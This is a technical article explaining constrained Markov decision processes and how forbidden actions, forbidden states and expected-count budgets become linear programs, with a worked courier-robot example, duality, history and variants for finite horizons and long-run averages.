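# Linear programs for Markov decision processes with forbidden actions, forbidden states and limits on expected feature counts

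## What is a constrained Markov decision process?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice. At each step, a decision maker picks an action, earns a reward, and moves, partly by chance, to a new situation. A constrained MDP adds rules that forbid certain actions or situations, or that limit the expected total of something unwanted, such as near misses or energy used. Operations researchers used early versions to decide when to replace worn machines. Today the model is a standard starting point for safe reinforcement learning, the study of software that learns by trial and error how to earn reward without breaking rules.

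When there are finitely many situations and actions and their effects are known, a constrained MDP can be written as a linear program, a well-understood type of optimisation problem. Its variables are the expected discounted numbers of times that the decision maker takes each action in each situation (the occupancy measure). Rules of the kinds just listed become linear constraints on these variables. Solving the program with and without a rule therefore shows exactly how much the rule reduces the achievable reward.

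### The model

*Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* (Puterman and Chan, 2022) gives the example of a retailer whose software checks the stock every midnight and places orders with suppliers. The stock level is the state s, and the size of the order is the action a. The next state also depends on the next day's sales, which nobody can foresee. The model also includes a transition probability P(s′|s,a) for every possible next state s′, a reward r(s,a) for each action in each state, and a starting distribution μ, which gives the probability of each first state. The process is called "Markov" because transition probabilities and rewards are assumed to depend on the past only through the current state and action. The state must therefore include everything relevant, such as today's weather if it affects tomorrow's sales.

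A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It may depend on the whole history so far. It is stationary if it depends only on the current state, and deterministic if it never randomises. The value of a policy is its expected discounted total reward,

V(π) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ],

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.8, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 6.4. Discounting can express impatience, but it can also express the risk of interruption. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, recall that a discounted process is equivalent to one that an outside event may end at any step. For γ = 0.8 that event has probability 0.2 each time.

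A constrained MDP has, besides the reward, one or more further quantities φ₁, …, φₘ, each with a budget. The feature count of φᵢ under a policy is its expected discounted total, computed just like the value but with φᵢ(s,a) in place of r(s,a). The problem is then to

maximise V(π) over all policies π, subject to E[ φᵢ(s₀,a₀) + γ φᵢ(s₁,a₁) + γ² φᵢ(s₂,a₂) + … ] ≤ bᵢ for every i.

Papers differ in whether they minimise a cost or maximise a reward, and in whether they set upper or lower limits. Changing signs converts any of these versions into any other.

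The best policy in a constrained MDP can depend on the starting distribution and may have to randomise, whereas an ordinary MDP has a deterministic stationary policy that is best from every starting state. Csaba Szepesvári's 2020 blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows this with a two-state example. Moving from Left to Right scores +1 on the goal and −1 on a second scale. Staying in Left scores 0 on both, and staying in Right scores +1 on both. Suppose that only the first step counts (γ = 0) and that the expected score on the second scale may not fall below 0. If the process always starts in Left, the only permissible policy is to stay there. If it starts in Left with probability 0.75, the best policy moves right from Left with probability 1/3, because the positive scores from starts in Right offset the negative ones. If it starts in Left with probability 0.5 or less,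 the policy can always move right.

### Three kinds of rule

Some constraints forbid an action, either in every state or only in certain states. For example, a car must not drive on at a red light. The driver controls this action directly, so obeying the rule means removing it from the available options.

A car must also never be standing on a level crossing when a train comes through. This rule forbids a state, which a driver can't choose directly. The car ends up on the tracks through earlier actions and bad luck, for instance when it pulls forward and the queue ahead then stops moving. Forbidding the state therefore also forbids every action that could lead to it, including actions that usually turn out fine.

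Hard braking needs a different kind of rule, because a car sometimes has to brake hard to be safe, but a policy that leads to a hard stop on every trip is a bad one. The natural rule is a limit on the expected count, such as an expected discounted number of hard stops of at most 0.1 per trip. This permits any particular hard stop and limits only how often they happen on average, over all the ways a trip could go.

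*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes limits on expected totals from "instantaneous constraints", which have to hold at every step. Its examples of instantaneous constraints include a minimum distance between vehicles, a maximum torque in a robot's joints and an altitude corridor for a drone. Exceeding the maximum torque once can ruin the hardware, even if the average torque is within the limit.

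The formal definition above mentions only budgets, but it can also express bans. A ban is a budget of zero on a feature φ that equals 1 when the forbidden action or state occurs and 0 otherwise. Because the count of φ is never negative, an expected value of zero means the count is zero with probability 1.

### Why state a rule separately from the goal?

Szepesvári hesitates to replace all constraints with reward penalties, such as points subtracted for each hard stop, mainly because people tend to have several objectives in mind from the start. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives the examples of a government that wants to limit the spread of a virus while maintaining economic productivity, and a robot that must keep up a certain success rate while running cheaply and smoothly. Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, gives a more everyday example from inventory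 management, which is to minimise total costs while keeping the shortage below a given number. A shop manager can probably name a tolerable shortage more easily than the money value of a disappointed customer.

Sometimes nobody knows the right penalty. *Probability Bounds in Replacement Policies for Markov Systems*, published in *Management Science* in 1969, considers a system whose operators know only that a failure costs orders of magnitude more than a replacement. That is too vague to define a reward function, but the operators can still cap the average hazard and maximize the expected time between replacements under that cap. The paper also includes a sensitivity analysis, which gives the range of costs for which an ordinary minimum-cost problem would have the same solution. The two approaches are essentially equivalent in this setting, so by choosing the cap, the operators indirectly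 decide how costly a failure is.

Limits also tend to have a different source from the goal. For example, airspace regulations fix the altitudes at which a drone may fly, and its operator may not break them to deliver faster. Modelling the limits separately from the goal makes this explicit. People usually write such rules by hand, although a learning system can also infer them from demonstrations.

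Not everyone accepts that the separation is needed. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, on the narrower of the two readings that Szepesvári considers, is that a single reward function suffices for any problem we want an intelligent agent to solve. Constrained MDPs contradict that reading unless the limits can always be translated back into one reward.

### Linear programs

A linear program is the problem of choosing values for variables to maximise a weighted sum of them, called the objective, while keeping other weighted sums within limits, called constraints. In the notation of *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems* (Kallenberg, 1983), the problem is to maximise pᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, where x is the list of variables and p, A and b contain fixed numbers.

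A small example of a linear program is to maximise 3u + 2v subject to u + v ≤ 4, u ≤ 3 and u, v ≥ 0. The permitted points form a four-sided region with corners, or vertices, at (0,0), (3,0), (3,1) and (0,4). The objective equals 0, 9, 11 and 8 at these vertices, and 11 is its maximum over the whole region. In general, if a linear program with nonnegative variables has an optimal solution, it has one at a vertex. With more variables, the region becomes a higher-dimensional solid with flat faces, called a polytope if it is bounded, but it still has finitely many vertices. The simplex method, which George Dantzig developed in 1947, searches among them.

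Adding the rule v ≤ 0.5 removes the top of the region. The best vertex is now (3, 0.5), and the maximum drops from 11 to 10. An extra constraint can never raise the maximum, because it only removes points. The maximum stays the same if at least one optimal point remains. If no points remain, the constraints contradict one another and the program is infeasible.

### From inventory control to safe reinforcement learning

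Kallenberg's monograph traces MDPs to Richard Bellman in 1957 and Ronald Howard in 1960, and linear programs for them appeared at nearly the same time. *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models* (Manne, 1959) used the joint probabilities of being in state i and making decision j as the unknowns. The version published in *Management Science* in April 1960, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions* (Manne, 1960), applied the idea to inventory control. Manne's programs concerned the long-run average cost per period. Kallenberg credits the discounted case to François d'Epenoux, whose article "Sur un problème de production et de stockage dans l'aléatoire" appeared in a French operations research journal, also in 1960. The English version is *A Probabilistic Production and Inventory Problem* (d'Epenoux, 1963). Several people were working on the same idea at the time. *Linear Programming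 in a Markov Chain* (Wolfe and Dantzig, 1959) names R. M. Oliver alongside Manne and d'Epenoux, and Kallenberg adds Guy de Ghellinck.

Constraints were first added to these programs for the problem of replacing equipment. Cyrus Derman of Columbia University had shown in a 1962 paper that linear programming yields optimal rules for several control problems. His 1963 paper, *Optimal Replacement and Maintenance Under Markovian Deterioration with Probability Bounds on Failure*, maximises the expected time between replacements while keeping the probabilities of replacement through certain undesirable states below prescribed numbers. This problem is a constrained MDP, though it was not yet called one. Peter Kolesar's 1967 paper, *Randomized Replacement Rules which Maximize the Expected Cycle Length of Equipment*, bounds the probability of failure in service, and its solution may randomise, as the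 title indicates.

Derman's *Finite state Markovian decision processes* (1970) devotes a chapter to MDPs with additional constraints, which Kallenberg regards as the starting point for their study. Average rewards remained harder to handle, since a process can settle into one of several separate groups of states and never leave it. Derman and Arthur Veinott dealt with that case in *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* (1972). Kallenberg and Arie Hordijk later showed that the best policy under the average criterion may not be stationary. By contrast, constrained discounted problems always have a stationary optimal policy if any policy satisfies the constraints.

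In his 1983 monograph, Kallenberg wrote that linear programming was, as far as he knew, the only technique for constrained problems. By 1999 there was enough theory for a unified treatment, Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, whose competing objectives include delays, losses and throughput. The book became such a standard reference that a survey by Kushwaha and colleagues credits Altman with introducing the framework, but papers from the 1960s and 1970s show that it is much older. The survey describes constrained MDPs as the prevalent formalism in safe reinforcement learning, where most problems are too large for an exact linear program, so researchers use approximate methods. For small models with known probabilities, the linear program still gives the exact answer.

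### A courier robot

A small example illustrates each kind of rule. A courier robot starts at Depot with a parcel and chooses one of three routes. The quicker routes earn more reward but may take the robot into Plaza, a crowded square, where it can push through the crowd or wait. The discount factor is γ = 0.8.

| State | Action | Reward | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | short | 8 | Plaza with probability 0.5; otherwise the job ends |
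| Depot | middle | 6.5 | Plaza with probability 0.125; otherwise the job ends |
| Depot | long | 5 | The job ends |
| Plaza | push | 5 | The job ends |
| Plaza | wait | 0 | The job ends |

The end of the job counts as a state too, one in which the robot remains for ever and earns nothing.

Suppose the robot takes the short route, ends up in Plaza and pushes. The discounted total for that run is 8 + 0.8 × 5 = 12. If the job had ended after the first step, the total would have been 8. A policy's value is the average discounted total over such runs.

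"Never push" bans an action and leaves all three routes open. "Never enter Plaza" bans a state, and the robot can obey it only through its choice of action at Depot. A budget limits the expected discounted number of pushes or of visits to Plaza. A push or a visit to Plaza can happen only at the second step, so each adds 0.8 to the discounted count for that run.

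## How does choosing a policy become a linear program?

Suppose the courier robot takes the short route with probability p and otherwise the long one, and pushes with probability q if it ends up in Plaza. The value of this policy is 8p + 5(1 − p) + 0.8 × 0.5p × 5q, or 5 + 3p + 2pq. The last term multiplies two unknowns, so maximising this expression is not a linear program. In longer problems, the value contains products of more probabilities, because the chance of being in a given state at the tenth step, for example, depends on the choices at all the earlier steps.

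The products disappear if the unknowns represent how often the robot pushes in Plaza overall, instead of how likely it is to push once it is there.

### The occupancy measure

The occupancy measure of a policy is the list of numbers

x(s,a) = Pr(s₀=s, a₀=a) + γ Pr(s₁=s, a₁=a) + γ² Pr(s₂=s, a₂=a) + …,

one for each state s and action a. Each x(s,a) is the expected discounted number of times that the decision maker takes action a in state s. If the robot always takes the short route and always pushes, then x(Depot,short) = 1. It reaches Plaza with probability 0.5, one step later, so x(Plaza,push) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

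The value of a policy is a sum over time: at each step t, the expected reward is the sum of Pr(sₜ=s, aₜ=a) r(s,a) over all states and actions, and it has weight γᵗ. Adding up by state and action first, instead of by time, gives

V(π) = Σ r(s,a) x(s,a),

where the sum runs over all pairs (s,a). The order of addition makes no difference because the rewards are bounded and γ is less than 1. For the robot, the formula gives 8 × 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 10. As *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, this removes the recursive structure of the expected return, in which the worth of each state depends on the worth of the next. The same step works for any other quantity φ, so every feature count is also a weighted sum of the x(s,a).

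Many papers multiply x by 1 − γ, which makes its entries sum to 1 like probabilities. Anyone who takes a budget from such a paper has to divide it by 1 − γ to use it here. With γ = 0.8, a budget of 0.1 becomes 0.5.

### The flow equations

A list of nonnegative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when the visits to each state are accounted for by starting there or by transitions into it. Most lists fail this condition. For example, a robot that always takes the long route can't also push 0.4 times in Plaza, because it never gets there.

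To derive it, take any policy and any state s′, and add up x(s′,a) over the actions. The result is the expected discounted number of visits to s′:

Σₐ x(s′,a) = Pr(s₀=s′) + γ Pr(s₁=s′) + γ² Pr(s₂=s′) + …

The first term is the starting probability μ(s′). For the others, note that the process can be in s′ at step t+1 only by moving there from some state s under some action a, so

Pr(sₜ₊₁=s′) = Σ P(s′|s,a) Pr(sₜ=s, aₜ=a),

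with the sum over all pairs (s,a). Substituting this into every term after the first and taking out one factor of γ leaves the series that defines x(s,a). The result is the flow equation for s′:

Σₐ x(s′,a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) x(s,a).

The left side counts visits to s′, and the right side counts starts in s′ plus discounted arrivals. The derivation doesn't require a stationary policy, so the equations hold even for a policy that depends on the whole history. Summing them over all states gives T = 1 + γT, where T is the sum of all the x(s,a), so T = 1/(1−γ).

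Choosing a policy then becomes the following problem:

maximise Σ r(s,a) x(s,a) subject to the flow equation for every state and x(s,a) ≥ 0 for every pair.

The rewards, transition probabilities and starting probabilities are fixed numbers, so this is a linear program. Liu and Li (2026), in *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, write its equations in matrix form as (D − γP)x = μ, apart from a change of letter. P holds the transition probabilities, and D sums the entries of x over the actions in each state. The nonnegative solutions form the occupancy polytope, which is bounded because the entries of x are nonnegative and have a fixed total.

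For the courier, the flow equations at Depot and Plaza are

x(Depot,short) + x(Depot,middle) + x(Depot,long) = 1,

x(Plaza,push) + x(Plaza,wait) = 0.4 x(Depot,short) + 0.1 x(Depot,middle).

The coefficients 0.4 and 0.1 are the chances of ending up in Plaza (0.5 and 0.125) multiplied by the discount factor. The equation for the end state only fixes how long the robot stays there, so we can leave it out.

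The objective is 8 x(Depot,short) + 6.5 x(Depot,middle) + 5 x(Depot,long) + 5 x(Plaza,push). Waiting earns nothing, so the best solution has x(Plaza,wait) = 0, and every visit to Plaza is a push. Replacing x(Plaza,push) by the right side of the second equation turns the objective into

10 x(Depot,short) + 7 x(Depot,middle) + 5 x(Depot,long).

The three variables sum to 1, so the maximum is 10, reached when x(Depot,short) = 1 and x(Plaza,push) = 0.4. Without any rules, the robot should take the short route and push.

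### From visit counts back to a policy

The program would be of little use if some of its solutions came from no policy at all, because the maximum could then be a value that nobody can achieve. For discounted problems, this never happens. Given a solution x, write X(s) for the sum of x(s,a) over the actions, and define a stationary policy by

π(a|s) = x(s,a) / X(s)

wherever X(s) is positive. Where X(s) is zero, any choice will do. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, give a short proof that the occupancy measure of this policy is exactly x. The version here uses the same idea.

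By construction, x(s,a) = π(a|s) X(s) in every state. Putting this into the flow equations gives

X(s′) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛ X(s) P_π(s′|s),

where P_π(s′|s) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under π. The true visit counts of π satisfy the same equations, by the derivation above. Let d(s) be the difference between X(s) and the true count. Subtracting one set of equations from the other leaves d(s′) = γ Σₛ d(s) P_π(s′|s). Now add up the absolute values over all s′. The probabilities of moving out of each state sum to 1, so the total on the right is at most γ times the total on the left. As γ is less than 1, both totals must be zero. Hence X(s) is the true number of visits to each state, and x(s,a) is the true number of times that π takes each action there.

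It follows that policies that use history can do no better than stationary ones. For any policy with occupancy measure x, the stationary policy built from x has the same occupancy measure. The two policies therefore have the same value and the same expected feature counts, so they meet the same limits.

For example, suppose the robot tosses a fair coin to choose between the short and the middle route, then pushes if it came by the short route and waits if it came by the middle one. The state "Plaza" doesn't include the route, so this policy needs memory. Its occupancy measure has x(Plaza,push) = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2 and x(Plaza,wait) = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.05. A robot without memory gets the same two values by pushing with probability 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, whichever way it came. The individual runs differ, since the second robot sometimes pushes after taking the middle route. If that combination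 matters, the modeller has to make the route part of the state.

The argument also works only if the reward and all the limited quantities have the same discount factor. Consider a process with a single state and two actions, a and b, and a policy that takes a at the first step and b ever after. The discounted count of a is 1 for any discount factor. A stationary policy that takes a with probability p has a count of p/(1−γ). With γ = 0.8 the counts match only when p = 0.2, but with γ = 0.5 that policy has a count of 0.4, so no stationary policy matches both. An operator may want different discount factors in order to discount revenue but give next year's injuries the same weight as this year's.

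Problems of this kind can also be much harder to solve. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites Eugene Feinberg's 2000 theorem that even deciding whether any policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard when there are m states and 2m − 1 constraints that all have different discount factors. "NP-hard" means that no known method solves the problem in time polynomial in its size.

### States that the policy never visits

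If the robot always takes the long route, X(Plaza) = 0 and the formula for π gives 0/0. Policies that differ only in whether the robot pushes or waits in Plaza have the same occupancy measure and the same value, because it never goes there. The solution of the program therefore doesn't determine what the robot should do in Plaza. This is harmless if the model is right, but if the real robot sometimes ends up in Plaza on the long route, it will do whatever the programmer filled in.

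One remedy is to give every state a positive starting probability, which forces a choice in each state. According to the lecture notes *Linear programming formulation*, the optimal policy does not depend on these probabilities as long as they are all positive. That holds without budgets, but with a budget the best policy can depend on the starting distribution, as in the example with Left and Right. It is safer to solve the constrained problem with the true starting distribution first, then choose actions for the unvisited states separately.

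### Averaging policies and averaging occupancy measures

The value is linear in x, so the average of two occupancy measures has the average of their values. This can fail if we average the policies' action probabilities instead. For example, "short, then push" has value 10, and "middle, then wait" has value 6.5. The average of their occupancy measures is the one in the coin-toss example, which has value 8.25. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that picks each route with probability 0.5 and pushes in Plaza with probability 0.5, which has a value of only 7.875.

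The two averages differ because the first policy visits Plaza four times as often as the second, 0.4 against 0.1. Four fifths of the mixture's visits to Plaza therefore come from the first policy, so its action there must get a weight of 0.8. In general, each policy's weight in a state must be proportional to how often it visits that state. Syed and colleagues use this fact to turn a lottery over several policies into one stationary policy with the same value. For long-run averages, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) derives a weighting of the same form for two deterministic policies that differ in one state.

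*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes policy optimisation in general as a nonconvex problem in the policy's own parameters but a linear program in the occupancy measure. The nonlinear step is the division by X(s), which happens only once, after the program has found the best x.

### Vertices and deterministic policies

The program has an optimal solution at a vertex, and the vertices of the occupancy polytope are exactly the occupancy measures of the deterministic stationary policies. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) includes a proof of this.

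First, if x comes from a deterministic policy, then x is a vertex of the polytope. Otherwise x would lie strictly between two other points y and z of the polytope. Wherever x(s,a) is zero, y(s,a) and z(s,a) must also be zero, since neither can be negative. So y and z use the same action as x in every state they visit. All three therefore come from the same policy, which has only one occupancy measure, so y and z equal x, which is a contradiction.

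Second, suppose that x is a vertex. Then x is the only optimal point of the polytope for some reward function. Every ordinary MDP has a deterministic stationary optimal policy, whatever its rewards. The occupancy measure of that policy is also optimal, so it must be x.

We can also see the second part by counting positive variables. At a vertex of a linear program with k equations, at most k variables are positive. The occupancy program has one equation per state, so a vertex has at most as many positive variables as there are states. If every state has a positive starting probability, each state needs at least one positive variable. Each therefore has exactly one, and the policy never randomises.

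The courier has three routes and two actions in Plaza, so it has six deterministic policies. Its polytope has only five vertices, because "long, then push" and "long, then wait" have the same occupancy measure:

| Policy | x(Plaza,push) | x(Plaza,wait) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| short, then push | 0.4 | 0 | 10 |
| short, then wait | 0 | 0.4 | 8 |
| middle, then push | 0.1 | 0 | 7 |
| middle, then wait | 0 | 0.1 | 6.5 |
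| long | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The polytope is three-dimensional because there are five variables and two equations. It is a pyramid with the four policies that can reach Plaza at the corners of its base and the long route at its tip.

A problem this small can be solved by comparing the vertices, but the number of vertices can grow exponentially. In an example from *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026), a first action leads to one of m states, each twice as likely as the one before. Each state offers two final actions, one scoring 0 and the other scoring 1. Every way of choosing the final actions therefore gives a different expected total, just as every string of binary digits gives a different number. With m = 30, there are more than a billion vertices, but 61 variables and 31 equations describe the whole polytope.

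A budget cuts through the polytope and can create new vertices that correspond to randomised policies.

### The dual program

Every linear program has a partner, its dual, whose solutions give upper bounds on the maximum. To find it here, attach a number v(s) to each state, multiply the flow equation for each state by its number, and add up all the equations. After rearranging, this gives

Σ x(s,a) [ v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) ] = Σ μ(s) v(s).

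Suppose that the numbers satisfy

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every state s and action a.

Then each square bracket is at least r(s,a), so the left side is at least Σ r(s,a) x(s,a), which is the value of the policy. So for any such v, no policy has a value above Σ μ(s) v(s). The dual program minimises this bound subject to these inequalities. The lowest bound equals the highest value of any policy, a property of linear programs called strong duality.

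The constraints of the dual program are the Bellman inequalities. By Bellman's equation, the best value achievable from a state s is the largest, over all actions, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The best values therefore satisfy all the inequalities, with equality for every optimal action. The dual program finds these values, at least for the states that an optimal policy visits, and has no variables for the policy itself. Its variable v(s) is also the value gained per extra unit of starting probability at s.

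For the courier, v is 0 after the end of the job. In Plaza, pushing requires v(Plaza) ≥ 5 and waiting requires v(Plaza) ≥ 0, so the smallest possible number is 5. At Depot, the inequalities are

- short: v(Depot) ≥ 8 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 5 = 10
- middle: v(Depot) ≥ 6.5 + 0.8 × 0.125 × 5 = 7
- long: v(Depot) ≥ 5

The robot always starts at Depot, so the dual program minimises v(Depot). The minimum is 10, which confirms that the solution found earlier is optimal.

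The gap between the two sides of each inequality is how much a choice loses compared with the best one in the same state. It is 3 for the middle route, 5 for the long route, 5 for waiting, and 0 for the short route and for pushing. The equation above implies that any policy's value is 10 minus the sum of each x(s,a) times its gap. For "middle, then wait", that is 10 − 1 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 6.5, as in the table.

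Authors disagree about which of the two programs to call the "dual". Many start from the Bellman inequalities and call the occupancy program the dual, as Syed and colleagues do when they refer to the "Dual LP method". The mathematics is the same either way, because the dual of the dual is the original program.

### Size and solution time

With |S| states and |A| actions in each, the occupancy program has |S| × |A| variables and |S| equations. Each budget adds one inequality. Without budgets, the dual has |S| variables and |S| × |A| inequalities. For example, a warehouse model with 10,000 states and 5 actions in each has 50,000 occupancy variables and 10,000 equations. Most of the coefficients are zero if each action can lead to only a few next states.

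General methods solve any linear program in time polynomial in its size, including the number of digits in its coefficients. For MDPs without budgets, *A New Complexity Result on Solving the Markov Decision Problem* (Ye, 2005) presents the first algorithm for a fixed discount factor whose number of arithmetic operations has a polynomial bound that doesn't depend on the number of digits. For n states and discount factor γ, the bound grows like n⁴ (log(1/(1−γ)) + log n). The bound rises slowly with γ, since going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 only doubles the first logarithm.

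Two methods much older than that algorithm have the same property. *The Simplex and Policy-Iteration Methods Are Strongly Polynomial* (Ye, 2011) proves this for the simplex method with Dantzig's original rule for choosing the next step, and for Howard's policy iteration, which computes the values of the current policy and then switches each state to the action that is best under those values. Both bounds are better than the one from 2005. These theorems don't cover problems with budgets, but the general polynomial guarantee still applies.

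Fairly large problems are manageable. In 2008, Syed and colleagues used an ordinary desktop computer to solve programs with these flow equations and 64 further inequalities. Programs for a grid of 256 × 256 squares with four moves in each, or about 262,000 state-action pairs, took just under ten minutes on average.

The main obstacle is the number of states. Twenty yes-or-no facts give more than a million combinations, and a robot arm with continuous joint angles has infinitely many states. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) therefore describes linear programming as unsuitable for high-dimensional or continuous control. Its method trains a neural network in small steps, but still defines the set of safe policies by adding budget constraints to the occupancy polytope.

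### Finite horizons

If the process stops after a fixed number of steps, the best action can depend on how much time is left. One x(s,a) per pair is then too few, because it merges visits at different times. Mifrani and Noll (2025), in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*, use a separate set of variables xₜ(s,a) for each step, equal to the probability of being in s and taking a at that step. The flow equations link each step to the next:

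Σₐ xₜ₊₁(s′,a) = Σ Pₜ(s′|s,a) xₜ(s,a).

The policy again chooses action a in state s at step t with probability xₜ(s,a) divided by the sum of xₜ(s,·) over all actions, so it may change from step to step. No discounting is needed, and rewards and transition probabilities may vary over time.

This program is larger than the one for a discounted problem. With T time points, the last of which only records the final state, it has |S| × T equations and (T − 1) × K + |S| variables, where K is the number of state-action pairs. For 100 states, 5 actions in each and 50 time points, that makes 5,000 equations and 24,600 variables. A discounted problem with the same states and actions has 100 equations and 500 variables.

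Mifrani and Noll are mainly interested in problems with several reward functions and no agreed way to weigh them. They look for efficient policies, where a policy is efficient if no other policy does at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. Mifrani had shown earlier that the natural extension of Bellman's equations to several rewards does not give an algorithm for finding deterministic efficient policies. The linear program does, because these policies correspond to vertices, which a computer can search one by one.

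### Undiscounted totals

Some problems, such as a delivery or a game, have no fixed horizon but do end eventually. With γ = 1, x(s,a) is the expected number of times that the decision maker takes a in s before the end. The courier's job always ends within two steps, so these expected counts are finite. The policy "Short, then push" has x(Plaza,push) = 0.5 and value 10.5.

Suppose the robot has a third action in Plaza, circling the square, which always leads back to Plaza. With γ = 1, a robot that circles for ever has an infinite count. The flow equations also allow false counts, because x(Plaza,circle) appears on both sides of the equation for Plaza and cancels. It can therefore be 1,000 even if the robot takes the long route and never visits Plaza. If circling earned any positive reward, the program would have no maximum. With γ = 0.8, the equation would require x(Plaza,circle) to be zero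 for a robot that never visits Plaza. The proof of the converse used γ < 1 to rule out these false counts.

Piunovskiy and Zhang study such problems while allowing infinitely many states and policies that never finish. They prove that every extreme point among the finite occupancy measures still comes from a deterministic stationary policy. But these finite measures may have no common bound. For example, a decision maker who can stop at any step has a finite count whichever step they choose, but no number exceeds all of these counts. For constrained problems, Piunovskiy and Zhang therefore assume nonnegative costs and conditions under which a policy with infinite counts can't be optimal.

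### Long-run averages

For a system that runs indefinitely, such as a server or a power station, the natural criterion is often the average reward per step. The variables are then the long-run fractions of time q(s,a) that the process spends on each pair. They sum to 1, and the flow equations lose both the starting term and the discount factor:

Σₐ q(s′,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) q(s,a).

How the states connect determines whether these equations describe exactly what policies can achieve. An MDP is unichain if, under every stationary policy, the process ends up in a single group of states that it keeps revisiting. In that case, the theory carries over almost unchanged. Luo and Pappas show that every solution comes from a stationary policy, that the vertices are the deterministic policies, and that neighbouring vertices differ in the action for one state.

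In other MDPs, a stationary policy can get trapped. For example, suppose a guard starts in room A and at each step either stays put or switches between rooms A and B. The guard earns 1 for each step of staying in B but may spend at most half the time there. The flow equations allow the guard to spend half the time staying in A and half staying in B, without ever switching, for an average reward of 0.5. But a guard who never switches stays in A forever. A guard who switches with probability 0.01 at each step spends half the time in each room and earns an average of 0.495. Switching less often brings the average closer to 0.5, but no stationary policy reaches it.

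This example is weakly communicating, which roughly means that the decision maker can get from any state to any other, apart from some states that the process always leaves for good. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, point out that the set of achievable q may then be nonconvex, so the constrained problem over stationary policies is no longer equivalent to a linear program. They prove that strong duality still holds. If at least one stationary policy satisfies the constraint, then the best value, or the limit that policies can approach, equals the lowest upper bound obtainable by replacing the constraint with a linear penalty. For the guard, a penalty of 1 per unit of time in B above the limit gives a bound of exactly 0.5.

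The proof compares the achievable set with the polytope of all solutions to the flow equations. The achievable set is missing only some of the polytope's boundary points, so policies can get arbitrarily close to the best value in the polytope. The missing points don't change the upper bound either. Once the constraint is replaced by a linear penalty in the objective, some vertex of the polytope is optimal, and the achievable set contains every vertex. Strong duality, a standard fact about linear programs, therefore holds for the achievable set as well as for the polytope.

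The proof needs a stationary policy that connects all the states the process can keep returning to. In a general MDP, the process may be unable to leave some groups of states, so such a policy may not exist. Yu and colleagues leave open whether strong duality over stationary policies holds for general MDPs.

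## How does the program rule out an action or a state?

The equation x(s,a) = 0 forbids action a in state s. Forbidding the action everywhere takes one such equation for each state. Deleting these variables instead gives the same maximum and makes the program smaller.

The deletion leaves the program of an ordinary MDP with fewer actions, so the results for ordinary MDPs still hold and some deterministic stationary policy is optimal. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* includes such bans in its definition of the model, through a set Z of permitted state-action pairs that must contain at least one pair for every state.

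The geometry of the occupancy polytope leads to the same answer. Banning action a in state s keeps only the points with x(s,a) = 0, which form a face of the polytope because x(s,a) is never negative. Every vertex of a face is also a vertex of the whole polytope, so a ban can remove vertices but never create new ones. For the courier, banning "push" leaves a triangular face of the pyramid, with vertices at "short, then wait" (value 8), "middle, then wait" (6.5) and "long" (5). The robot should therefore take the short route and wait if it ends up in Plaza. In the dual program, deleting the variable for "push" deletes its inequality, v(Plaza) ≥ 5, so v(Plaza) can fall to 0 and v(Depot) to 8, the same value as the best remaining vertex.

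The equation x(Plaza,push) = 0 is slightly weaker than an instruction never to push, because it doesn't restrict what a policy would do in states it never visits. Whoever chooses actions for those states must therefore choose only permitted ones.

A list of permitted state-action pairs works as well as a list of forbidden ones. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, add ethical rules to the occupancy program of a self-driving car. One rule permits an action only if a "moral exemplar" took it in the same state in some recorded drive. The constraint is x(s,a) ≤ 1 for pairs that occur in the recordings and x(s,a) ≤ 0 for all others. But x is unnormalised, so it can exceed 1 when the car repeats an action, such as staying at its destination. The limit of 1 therefore restricts some permitted actions too. A limit of 1/(1−γ) would avoid this.

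### Banning a state

To forbid a state f, require that the total number of visits to it be zero:

Σₐ x(f,a) = 0.

The left side of this equation is also the left side of the flow equation for f, which therefore becomes

0 = μ(f) + γ Σ P(f|s,a) x(s,a).

No term on the right can be negative, so every term must be zero. The process therefore can't start in f, and x(s,a) = 0 for every pair that has any chance of leading to f. For the courier, a ban on Plaza gives 0 = 0.4 x(Depot,short) + 0.1 x(Depot,middle). This excludes the short and middle routes and leaves the long one, with value 5. The middle route would be excluded even if it led to Plaza only once in a million trips, because any positive coefficient forces x(Depot,middle) to be zero.

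If the program excludes every action in a state, it must also prevent the decision maker from reaching that state. The visits to the state sum to zero, so its flow equation excludes the state-action pairs that could lead to it. Banning both "push" and "wait" in Plaza therefore has the same effect as banning Plaza.

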